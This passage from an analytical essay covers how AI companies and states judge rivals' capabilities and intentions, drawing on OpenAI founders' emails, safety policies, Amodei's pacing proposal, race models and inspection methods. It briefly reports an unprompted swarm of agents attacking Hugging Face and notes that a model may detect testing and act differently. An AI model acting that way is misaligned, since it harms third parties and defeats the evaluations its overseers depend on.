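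An American official could argue that Beijing would hack American networks whatever the NSA did. Volt Typhoon supports this, since it began years before Mythos. It is less clear whether China will now put more effort into building its own equivalent of Mythos. China has reason to want one for defence alone, because Anthropic refused to let it use Mythos. Reports that Mythos has been used offensively give China further reason to build its own model quickly and to use it against American networks.

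## How AI companies judge one another

AI companies also decide what to build partly based on what they expect a rival to do. OpenAI's founders left an unusually full record of this in years of private emails about Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and his co-founder Sam Altman, its chief executive, made the emails public.

### What OpenAI's founders believed about DeepMind

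Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis continued to run it. In May 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A congressional commission made the same comparison nine years later, about China. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which combines court documents with messages that OpenAI published.

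Altman did not say what Google would do wrong, and he didn't need to if one accepts that somebody will build very powerful AI and that a new non-profit would handle it better than the leading company. OpenAI launched in December 2015, and its founders kept bringing up Google when they discussed pay, computers and money.

| Date | Belief about the rival | Evidence in the emails | What the writer wanted |
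|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | DeepMind will make huge counteroffers to "kill" OpenAI | Word that DeepMind was "cornering people" at a conference | Pay rises of $100,000 to $200,000 |
| February 2016 | DeepMind has a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" | None | Higher pay offers |
| July 2017 | Google Brain, another Google laboratory, has about 100,000 graphics processors | Published experiments and talk of exhausted quotas | 5,000 processors instead of 600 |
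| January 2018 | OpenAI faces "certain failure relative to Google" | A count of conference papers | A major expansion of OpenAI, of Tesla's AI work, or both |

The founders' evidence about Google's capability was patchy, though better than their evidence about its intentions. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on AI at Tesla, reported that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. He warned that this was an imperfect measure because some companies cared less about publishing. Musk sent his verdict of "certain failure" 42 minutes later. Greg Brockman, another founder, objected that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers.

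Musk gave no evidence for the "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it and knew Hassabis, so he may have been relying on private conversations. PC Gamer asks whether the founders distrusted Hassabis himself or just did not want Google to control AGI. The emails support both readings, since Altman wrote about Google and others wrote about "Demis". One commenter on the archive suggested that Hassabis's skill at Diplomacy, a board game that rewards betraying allies, was a reason for caution, but it is very weak evidence of what he would do with AGI.

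In February 2016 Musk also guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and led its research, replied that the field still lacked key ideas and was "doing pretty badly with language". Hedging against an unlikely disaster can make sense, but anyone who inflates the probability to be safe, and then spends heavily because the loss would be terrible, counts the same caution twice.

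#### DeepMind's side

Hassabis wrote to Musk in January 2016 about OpenAI's plan to publish its work openly. He warned that this would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might make the world more dangerous. The version released earlier omitted the sender's name, but a document from the 2026 trial identifies him, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

Hassabis had some reason to discourage openness, because it helped OpenAI to recruit researchers. But Google could have used whatever OpenAI published, and Karpathy later wrote to Musk that open research might help Google "for free". Hassabis's warning was therefore not purely self-interested. Sutskever answered within hours that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "Open" meant sharing the benefits, not necessarily the science. Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever and Musk had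 accepted part of Hassabis's argument, but seven weeks later Musk was still describing DeepMind as a would-be ruler of the world.

#### The same suspicion inside OpenAI

In 2017, OpenAI's founders negotiated over turning it into a company. Musk wanted initial control but said he did not want to control AGI in the end. In September, Brockman and Sutskever told him that, like him, they feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to put Musk in a position to become a dictator if he chose. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes this as the heart of the dispute.

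Brockman and Sutskever judged Musk by what the proposed structure would allow him to do. They had also watched him bargain for months, which they had not done with Hassabis. Musk had insisted on being chief executive while saying that he hated the job, and they took this as better evidence than his promise. They were suspicious of Altman too, and told him they did not understand why the same title mattered so much to him. The founders could not settle one another's intentions even though they talked every week, so they had little basis for confidence about those of Hassabis, who was in London.

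### Did fear of Google cause the spending?

The pay rises are the clearest case. Altman proposed them on the day he heard about DeepMind's counteroffers, and Brockman later recorded that OpenAI had raised every founding employee's salary by $100,000 the day after it launched. In return, it asked them to promise to ignore other offers.

Spending by Google and Facebook also influenced the size of the donation OpenAI announced. Musk wanted a much bigger figure than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with their spending, so he proposed a commitment of $1 billion and offered to cover any shortfall. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI says it raised far less than that as a non-profit, with less than $45 million coming from Musk and more than $90 million from others.

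OpenAI would have needed more computers regardless of Google. Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that it needed ten times as many processors "in order to be capable of accomplishing our projects even in theory". He believed that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Google was a factor in his more ambitious request for an "overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the company Cerebras.

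The emails show that the plan to change to a for-profit company was already under way when China became an extra argument for it, much as Japan had been for DARPA. On 13 July 2017, Brockman reported that Musk thought a non-profit might no longer be right, and that he and Sutskever shared this view. Sutskever's update of 20 July listed "designing the for-profit structure" among the next tasks. On 21 July, a day after China's State Council released its AI plan, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about it. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely.

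By early 2018 Musk and Brockman both believed that OpenAI had to change to compete with Google. Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI, while Musk, who ran Tesla, decided that attaching it to Tesla was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". Karpathy had made a serious case for this, estimating that DeepMind spent about $250 million on operations in 2016 and arguing that only an established business could pay for research on Google's scale. Musk and Brockman's shared view of Google did not establish which plan was better, and each man preferred the one he would lead.

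Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he put its chance of being relevant next to Google at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change, and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately". In March 2019 OpenAI created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, with anything more going to the non-profit. Altman explained that OpenAI had been unable to raise enough through donations. In a message from October 2020, listed by Internal Tech Emails, he still wrote that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars".

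techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes how such exhibits came out piece by piece during the trial. They added names and later messages, including the fact that Hassabis was the person in whose hands Musk had said humanity's future lay. These messages show how long the fear lasted, but they do not supply the missing evidence for it.

Musk gave DeepMind a little over a 10 percent chance of building AGI within two or three years, so its failure to do so does not refute his forecast. DeepMind is also not the leader that the founders expected. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that by September 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated progress. This could mean either that the founders overestimated Google or that the money they raised changed the result. It does not show what Hassabis would have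 done with a decisive lead.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 contained its first published rule that depended on a judgement about a rival. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This would typically apply once the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success" within two years. To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to predict a rival's progress and trust its values. Given what Brockman and Sutskever had written about Hassabis, they seem unlikely to have accepted DeepMind as such a project, even though he had warned OpenAI about safety himself.

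Seven years later, OpenAI adopted a rule for less trustworthy rivals. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets safeguards for models that could cause severe harm, but lets OpenAI relax them if another leading developer, in the words of the company's announcement, "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". A high-risk system might be one that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if an attacker can use another company's model instead.

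OpenAI attached four conditions to the adjustment. It would first have to "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI could confirm part of this by testing the released model's abilities and how often it refuses dangerous requests. Outsiders cannot see other safeguards, such as monitoring of suspicious accounts or protection of the model's weights against theft. A rival may look careless because testers cannot see its best safeguards.

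This matters because the promise to stay ahead of the rival only works if OpenAI measures the rival correctly. Suppose two companies both follow this rule, both start with safeguards worth 10 points, and each underestimates the other by 2:

- the first company sees 8, and lowers its own safeguards to 9
- the second company sees 7, and lowers its own to 8
- the first company now sees 6, and lowers its own to 7

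Each company believes throughout that it is the safer one, and neither wants a race to the bottom. Neither would have had a reason to start one if both had judged each other correctly. If a company publishes each adjustment it makes, its rival has a chance to correct the error, though the rival may have to reveal security measures to do so.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge for cases where Anthropic does not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, because if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may soon have the strongest models. But it makes Anthropic's safety measures depend on how advanced its competitors' models are, which Anthropic cannot observe directly.

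If Anthropic finishes a model in January and a competitor releases an equal one in June, Anthropic appears to have a five-month lead. But if the competitor finished its model in February and spent four months testing it, the lead was only one month. Anthropic doesn't know when the competitor finished, and the most cautious competitors will be the hardest to judge because they wait longest before releasing anything. A company that wants to continue development can also use this uncertainty to justify doing so, by assuming that rivals have better models they haven't released.

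The researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that anyone can measure the frontier, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* reports. OpenAI has suggested one measure, "perplexity", and in late 2026 it published the perplexity of its base models over time, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. A base model is one that has finished its first long stage of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4.

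Perplexity could show whether progress is speeding up at one company. It is less useful for comparing companies, which would have to use the same test text and split it into words or fragments the same way. It also misses the effects of later training, which can greatly improve a model's ability to write code or find software flaws. Rivals would also have to believe that OpenAI had included its best unreleased model.

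### Amodei's case for pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a rule for countries that resembles his company's rule about pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face that summer without being asked to.

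Under his three-step plan, companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

#### What he assumes about competitors

Amodei thinks that commercial pressure pushes companies towards carelessness, but that a good example can make them more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. He calls the result a "Race to the Top".

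Amodei's argument is plausible, since companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. OpenAI's founders used their moral reputation to recruit as well, and one employee reportedly said in 2015 that DeepMind's offers lacked "do the right thing" on their side. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he does not rule out that rivals would have adopted the same practices anyway. He also admits that the leading company has the most influence, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Whatever Anthropic intends, a competitor who can see only that its models are improving has reason to hurry.

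Amodei still considers a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Altman reasoned in much the same way about Google in 2015. Both men's belief that a worse actor would build the technology gave them a reason to build it themselves.

#### What he assumes about China

Amodei holds that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, but the American lead is commonly estimated at about seven months. By his own reasoning, democratic countries could not delay that long unless the lead grew or China slowed down too.

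This helps to explain why his call for a slowdown comes with measures against China. Besides the chip restrictions, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists better protection against theft and action against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic argues similarly, in a paper on two possible futures for 2028, that democracies mainly have to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei argued that if the United States and China were level, it would be rational for both to keep advancing AI because it has so much economic and military value. On this view, the United States needs a lead to be able to slow down.

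He also makes two claims about what China would do with a lead, which Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*. The first is that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", meaning the risks that AI does not do what people want. The second is that if they avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

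The first claim fits poorly with the rest of the essay. Amodei wrote the essay largely because an American company had lost control of its agents, and he concedes that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. Chinese developers may be even less careful, but to show this he would need to compare their safeguards or incident records with those of American developers.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He argues that a better model is not enough to produce drones, which also require factories, minerals, energy and trained units. He would accept a more specific claim, such as that China could break into American weapons systems undetected. This is a good objection to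 Amodei's wording, but some of the things Bauschard lists, such as manufacturing, are Chinese strengths, so they could make a Chinese lead in AI more dangerous.

He also notices that Amodei treats advanced AI as something that may escape human control, except when he discusses China, where he treats it as an obedient tool of the state. Amodei can answer that he covers both possibilities, since he mentions the alignment risks before the drones. But Amodei doesn't say how likely either is, and the two call for different policies. If the main danger is that nobody can control the systems, an American lead offers less protection.

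Amodei's preferred remedy could also provoke China. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before their advantage became permanent.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, connects Amodei's essay to a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four situations. In one, both sides pause, and in another, both race. In the third, both would prefer to pause but each fears the other will cheat. The column places Amodei's essay in the fourth, where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the column, this situation ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips.

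A simpler calculation suggests that chips could matter too. Suppose the laggard values winning at 100, has a 20 percent chance of winning if it sprints, and has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which it thinks would cost 100:

- as things stand, sprinting is worth 20 − 10 = 10
- if chip controls cut the chance of winning to 15 percent, it is worth 15 − 10 = 5
- if they cut the chance to 5 percent, it is worth 5 − 10 = −5
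- if the laggard instead comes to believe that losing control would cost 300, it is worth 20 − 30 = −10

Moderate chip controls leave the side that is behind racing to catch up, while very severe ones might stop it. Convincing that side of the danger works without weakening it, so a suspicious government would accept this approach more easily. The column criticises Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

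ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives estimates suggesting that Amodei's limit may also be too strict, because Chinese laboratories progress partly by following American ones. It concludes that the United States could regulate AI without waiting for an agreement with China.

#### How other companies replied

Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who had distrusted one another ten years earlier, all expressed support for Amodei within about two days. Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to admit outside evaluators as well. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk made no commitments, and his AI company had raised $20 billion to expand. Altman's promise was a riskier signal,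 because outside evaluators could discover things the company would prefer to keep quiet.

Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Altman named two main dangers: losing control of AI, and too much power in the hands of one person or company. OpenAI's founders feared the second danger from Hassabis and then from Musk. Altman now leads one of the companies that others have reason to fear in the same way.

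In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would suit the leader. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, made the broader accusation that the American companies wanted to "blunt China's AI advance", win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

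These motives are possible, and Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may also be genuine. The details of a pacing rule would be better evidence of motive than the essays are. A limit that bound the strongest model first would restrict Anthropic more than its rivals, while a fixed cost of compliance would mostly hurt small companies. In November Amodei went further and outlined legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei again asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

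### What companies can see of one another

Through recruiting and staff moves, companies learn things about their rivals that a state would need spies to discover. In February 2016 Brockman could list what Google, Facebook, DeepMind and Apple were offering particular researchers, because candidates and colleagues had told him. Amodei knew OpenAI from working there before he co-founded Anthropic. The nearest equivalent in the missile gap was Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who was executed for passing secrets to the United States and Britain.

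AI companies learn more about one another from published research. In July 2017, Sutskever knew from DeepMind's papers that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump. The OpenAI Charter predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce publication. That would also leave rivals with less information about one another. Ideas can also leak through blog posts and San Francisco house parties, according to ChinaTalk.

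Rival AI companies also trade with one another, whereas neither side in the missile gap bought launchers from the other. Altman told Musk in December 2018 that he was arranging to move OpenAI's computing "from Google to Microsoft". OpenAI had been renting computers from Google, the company it most feared. Google could presumably have seen how much computing power OpenAI used, though not necessarily what for.

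In other ways, companies are worse placed than states. They have no satellites or legal power to intercept messages. Competition law also makes it risky for them to agree on limits directly, while the United States and China can discuss limits without consulting a competition regulator. Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need government support, and The New Indian Express reports that he wants an exemption from antitrust law.

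A company's staff, papers and released models mostly show what it has done, and sometimes what it can do next. They are less useful for predicting what its leaders would do with a decisive advantage, because no company has yet had one. OpenAI's founders wrote to Hassabis, recruited from his employer and read his researchers' papers, but still had to guess what he would do with such an advantage.

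## What inspection could tell rivals, and what it would change

Inspectors could have counted DeepMind's processors and tested its unreleased models. OpenAI's founders would then have learned much about DeepMind's progress but little about what Hassabis would do if he won. Several economists and philosophers have used mathematical models to study how a race changes when rivals learn more about each other's capabilities, and they find that this knowledge can make the race safer or more dangerous.

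### How a race trades safety for speed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that compete to build a dangerous new technology, such as a powerful AI system or a biological weapon. The race works like this:

1. Each state starts with a capability, a number that stands for its money, researchers and equipment.
2. Each state chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
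3. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety.
4. The state with the higher performance is more likely to win. A number called decisiveness sets how much more likely.
5. The winner uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety. If it fails, the disaster hits both states equally.

A safe win is worth 1 to a state and a disaster 0. If its rival wins safely, the state gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. With an enmity of 0.9, losing is worth 0.1, which is nearly as bad as a disaster.

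A developer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−decisiveness × lead in performance)). If decisiveness is 0, the chance is 50 percent whatever the lead. If it is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance, and at very high values even a tiny lead makes winning almost certain.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then vary what the states know. With unknown information, neither state knows either capability. With private information, each knows only its own. With public information, each knows both. The unknown case is never riskier than the private one, because a state that does not know its own strength cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. With private information, strong states expect to win and take more care, while weak ones take more risks.

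### When disclosure calms a race and when it does not

The effect of disclosure is easiest to see in a race where the slightest lead wins. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the leader has a capability of 0.95. If the leader knows only its own capability, its safety level in the model is that capability divided by 1 plus enmity, which is 0.5. If it also knows the rival's capability, its safety level is the gap between the two capabilities divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

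| What the leader knows | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own capability | 0.95 / 1.9 = 0.5 | 50% |
| The rival is far behind, at 0.05 | 0.90 / 0.9 = 1 | 0% |
| The rival is close behind, at 0.86 | 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.1 | 90% |

A leader with a large lead can be completely safe and still win, but one with a small lead can give up almost none of it for safety. In this example, disclosure helps if the lead is larger than 0.45 and does harm if it is smaller.

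Averaging over many possible pairs of states, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is low and riskier when it is high. In their main example, the switch happens at a decisiveness of 6. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part, so close rivals gain little by cutting corners and have less reason to do so when they learn they are close.

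Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their main results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily and in secret. AI may be between these two stages. Yao Shunyu thinks that Chinese researchers can quickly reproduce a proven method, but that nobody knows whether continual learning will work. Common estimates put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about seven months. Nobody can say whether that is a close race in the sense used in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. If it is, and the race is decisive, inspectors who confirmed the gap could make both sides less careful.

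The historical evidence for the model is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American missile build-up. But the United States learned much the same information from satellite photographs in 1961. By the researchers' count, it had 40 missiles then and the Soviet Union had 4, yet it had more than 1,000 by 1965. The missile gap is also an awkward test, because the model is about the safety of a new technology and the missile race was largely about the number of missiles.

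The atomic bomb is a closer parallel, because it shows that new information about a rival can change a scientist's mind without stopping a programme that is already funded and under way. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But the Manhattan Project kept taking risks after Germany's defeat was in sight.

### Why other models reach different conclusions

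Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents a bleaker model of a race to AGI. The first country to deploy AGI takes the whole prize if the system is safe, and both countries suffer equally if it is not. Suppose the prize is worth 20, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, a disaster costs each country 100, and deployment costs 10:

- deploying first is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14
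- waiting while the rival deploys is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20

Deploying has a negative expected payoff, but waiting has a lower one. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this is true the "suicide region", and here it runs from 12.5 to 37.5. Making the disaster ten times as bad would lower both payoffs by 180, so it would not change the choice.

The result assumes that if a country waits, its rival will deploy an equally unsafe system. Monitoring could show that this is false. If inspectors report that the rival is at least a year from being able to deploy, a country that waits loses nothing during that year and can use it for safety research. But Tan expects monitoring to cause a sprint near the end, when a country that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. Tan argues for this in words and does not derive it from the equations. As a remedy, Tan proposes combining monitoring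 with an agreement to share the prize. If the two countries shared it equally, neither would gain by deploying first.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. In their model, which The New Indian Express applied to Amodei's essay, two states each choose whether to pause or race to superintelligence. The winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. The catastrophe can be much worse than defeat.

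For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, one can calculate from their equations how costly a catastrophe has to be before each will pause, provided the other does. The cost is measured in multiples of the value of a safe win, and the number after "0.15 /" is their measure of uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built at all:

- low uncertainty: (1 / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 / 0.1)) × 0.5 − 1 = 1.6
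- moderate uncertainty: (1 / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 / 0.2)) × 0.5 − 1 = 0.8

Doubling the uncertainty halves the cost at which a mutual pause becomes rational, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. This result is closer to that of Emery-Xu and colleagues than it first appears, because uncertainty about the technology is the reciprocal of decisiveness in the equations, so values of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to a decisiveness of 10 and 5. Both papers find that rivals are more careful when a small lead guarantees less.

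Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know the size of the gap, and only conjecture that a moratorium would be easier if they did not. The results of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty would make a moratorium easier in highly decisive races but not in others.

Tan's basic model differs from that of Roussel and colleagues mainly in what a state achieves by holding back. In Tan's, it achieves nothing, since the rival deploys anyway and the risk stays the same. Roussel and colleagues let a pause by both states remove the risk entirely. They also find a large middle range of costs, from 1.6 to 8.9 in the low-uncertainty example, in which each state would match the other's choice to pause or race. Inspection would be most useful in that range, because each side would only need to know that the other had paused.

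### Costly signals

A rival that refuses inspectors can still show good intentions by doing something that would not be worthwhile for an insincere actor. Suppose an AI company that accepts a year of outside oversight gains a reputation for caution worth 3 units. A careful company loses 1 unit from the oversight, and a reckless one loses 5 because the overseers find more problems there. Only the careful company will accept, so accepting is evidence of caution. Most government statements after a summit are not evidence of good intentions, because sincere and insincere governments can both make them without losing anything.

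In the Georgetown study *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner describe four kinds of costly signal. Each has an example in AI:

- Tying one's hands means making a public promise that would be painful to break. Anthropic did this when it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.
- A sunk cost is one that the sender pays at the start and cannot recover. Anthropic had its first Claude ready in 2022 but held it back, and so gave up the chance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT.
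- With instalment costs, the sender goes on paying for as long as the commitment lasts. A company that gives outside evaluators a permanent place in its laboratory has to answer their questions every month.
- A reducible cost is high at first but falls if the sender is sincere. A developer that pays to make its models easier to interpret will recover some of the money if it really wants reliable models.

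The Anthropic examples show how hard such signals are to read. The company dropped part of its pause pledge in February 2026, so breaking the promise must have been less damaging than keeping it. Delaying Claude looks like a large sacrifice now, but few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to be so popular, and Anthropic may not have known how much it was giving up. Toner sat on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, when the study praised the delay. Altman objected to the comparison with OpenAI, which at least shows that a rival noticed the signal.

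Outsiders also have to know that the sender has given something up. A company that holds back a strong model gives up income, but a company with no such model could claim to be holding one back. For the signal to work, somebody outside the company needs to see the model.

### What inspectors could check

Researchers have proposed several ways for rivals to check on each other's AI work.

| Method | What it could establish | Maturity in 2026 |
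|---|---|---|
| Monitoring chips and data centres | How much computing power a rival has and where it is | Outsiders can estimate large sites; the United States and China have not agreed to let inspectors count chips |
| Records of training runs | The size of a declared run, its data and the behaviour it rewarded | Proposals and small experiments |
| On-site evaluators | What unreleased models can do and how well a company protects them | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI |
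| Tests of released models | The least that a model can do | Routine |

#### Chips and data centres

Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling. Analysts can estimate the size of such sites from satellite images, building permits and power connections, much as satellite images settled the Cold War dispute over whether the United States faced a missile gap with the Soviet Union.

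A photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. Small projects are also hard to monitor. The PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s in 2025 could have kept them in one room. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, so inspectors who counted only the chips in China would miss some of what those companies use.

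#### Records of training runs

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's parameters, and it changes if they change. The developer would keep a record of the data and the training steps. Inspectors would later choose part of the record, repeat that part of the training and check that it produces the same fingerprint.

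Inspectors could examine a random sample of the chips instead of every one. If 2 percent of the chips had done undeclared work, a sample of 100 would have an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of including at least one of them.

Such records could settle some of the disputes over distillation by showing whether DeepSeek or Moonshot trained on Claude's answers. They could also show what behaviour a developer chose to reward. But repeated runs differ slightly for technical reasons, so inspectors need a way to tell these differences from ones caused by false records. They also have to know about all the chips, because a developer could train secretly on an undeclared cluster. No two rival states have tried the method on each other.

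#### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could test a model before its release, see how many chips the company uses and look at its security. Outsiders who have only a company's public tests and reports must trust the company on all of this.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps explain why access to unreleased models matters. In its model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research improves at a steady rate. The further the best model gets ahead of safety research, the greater the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If that risk is low enough, the companies race. If it is high enough, they can both keep to a safe pace even when each sees the other's new models only after a long delay. At intermediate levels of risk, a safe pace lasts only if the delay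 is short, because a longer delay lets a company that secretly cheats build a larger lead before its competitor responds.

Evaluators could shorten that delay, but not if they report only confidentially to the company that invited them, because its competitors would learn nothing. If they publish what they find, competitors may learn that a method works and copy it. Evaluators could instead publish a limited finding, for example that a company has no unreleased model above an agreed level of capability.

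A limited finding about safeguards would also help companies, such as OpenAI, whose safeguards depend on their competitors'. An evaluator who had seen two companies' safeguards could correct one that underestimated the other's.

The promises are a limited signal to China. Altman and Amodei made them voluntarily, and neither promise lets Chinese evaluators into American laboratories or American evaluators into Chinese ones. Beijing would have to trust evaluators chosen by American companies. For the same reason, Washington would probably not be satisfied if DeepSeek invited evaluators from a Chinese institute.

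#### Tests of released models

Governments and independent researchers routinely test released models, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3, and they do not need the developer's cooperation. Such tests give only a lower limit on capability, because a model may perform better with different supporting software or further training. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

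#### What no inspection can settle

Inspectors can use all of these methods to learn what a rival has or is doing. This can rule out some intentions, since a country with too few chips to train a frontier model is not about to deploy one, but other intentions would remain hidden.

An inspector could confirm that Mythos finds flaws in software, but not whether the NSA will report a particular flaw or keep it for an attack. An inspector in a Chinese laboratory could find that it had paused training, but not whether the party leadership would order it to resume once the Americans had stopped too. Neither side's inspectors could learn what the other side would do with a decisive lead, because its leaders may not have decided. Inspection makes these questions less urgent, because a government has less need to predict a change of plan if it will learn of the change in time to respond.

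### Inspection can expose secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) explains why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when doing so would save them money. An agreement needs enough inspection to show that nobody is cheating, but the same inspection can show a rival where a state is weak and what to attack. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both are sincere.

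One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To establish that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, United Nations inspectors had to search widely, including in places connected with his own security. He feared that their access would help the United States attack him, so he had reason to obstruct them even if he had no banned weapons to hide. In December 1998 American and British aircraft did bomb Iraq, and their targets included security organisations that inspectors had investigated.

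AI makes part of this problem worse, because an inspector can take away an efficient training method just by remembering it, which is not possible with a missile. Data centres may also host secret military work alongside commercial work. Telling inspectors where the data centres are would also give a rival a list of targets, and some proposals for cooperation that Fudenberg and Koh mention rely on the threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres.

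Researchers on AI verification reply that inspectors need to see much less than this suggests. Shavit's fingerprints reveal nothing useful about a model's parameters. Inspectors could repeat stretches of training on a computer kept inside the developer's building and take away only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a run exceeded a limit on computing power. Nuclear specialists have designed similar equipment that examines a warhead and shows only whether it matches a declared type.

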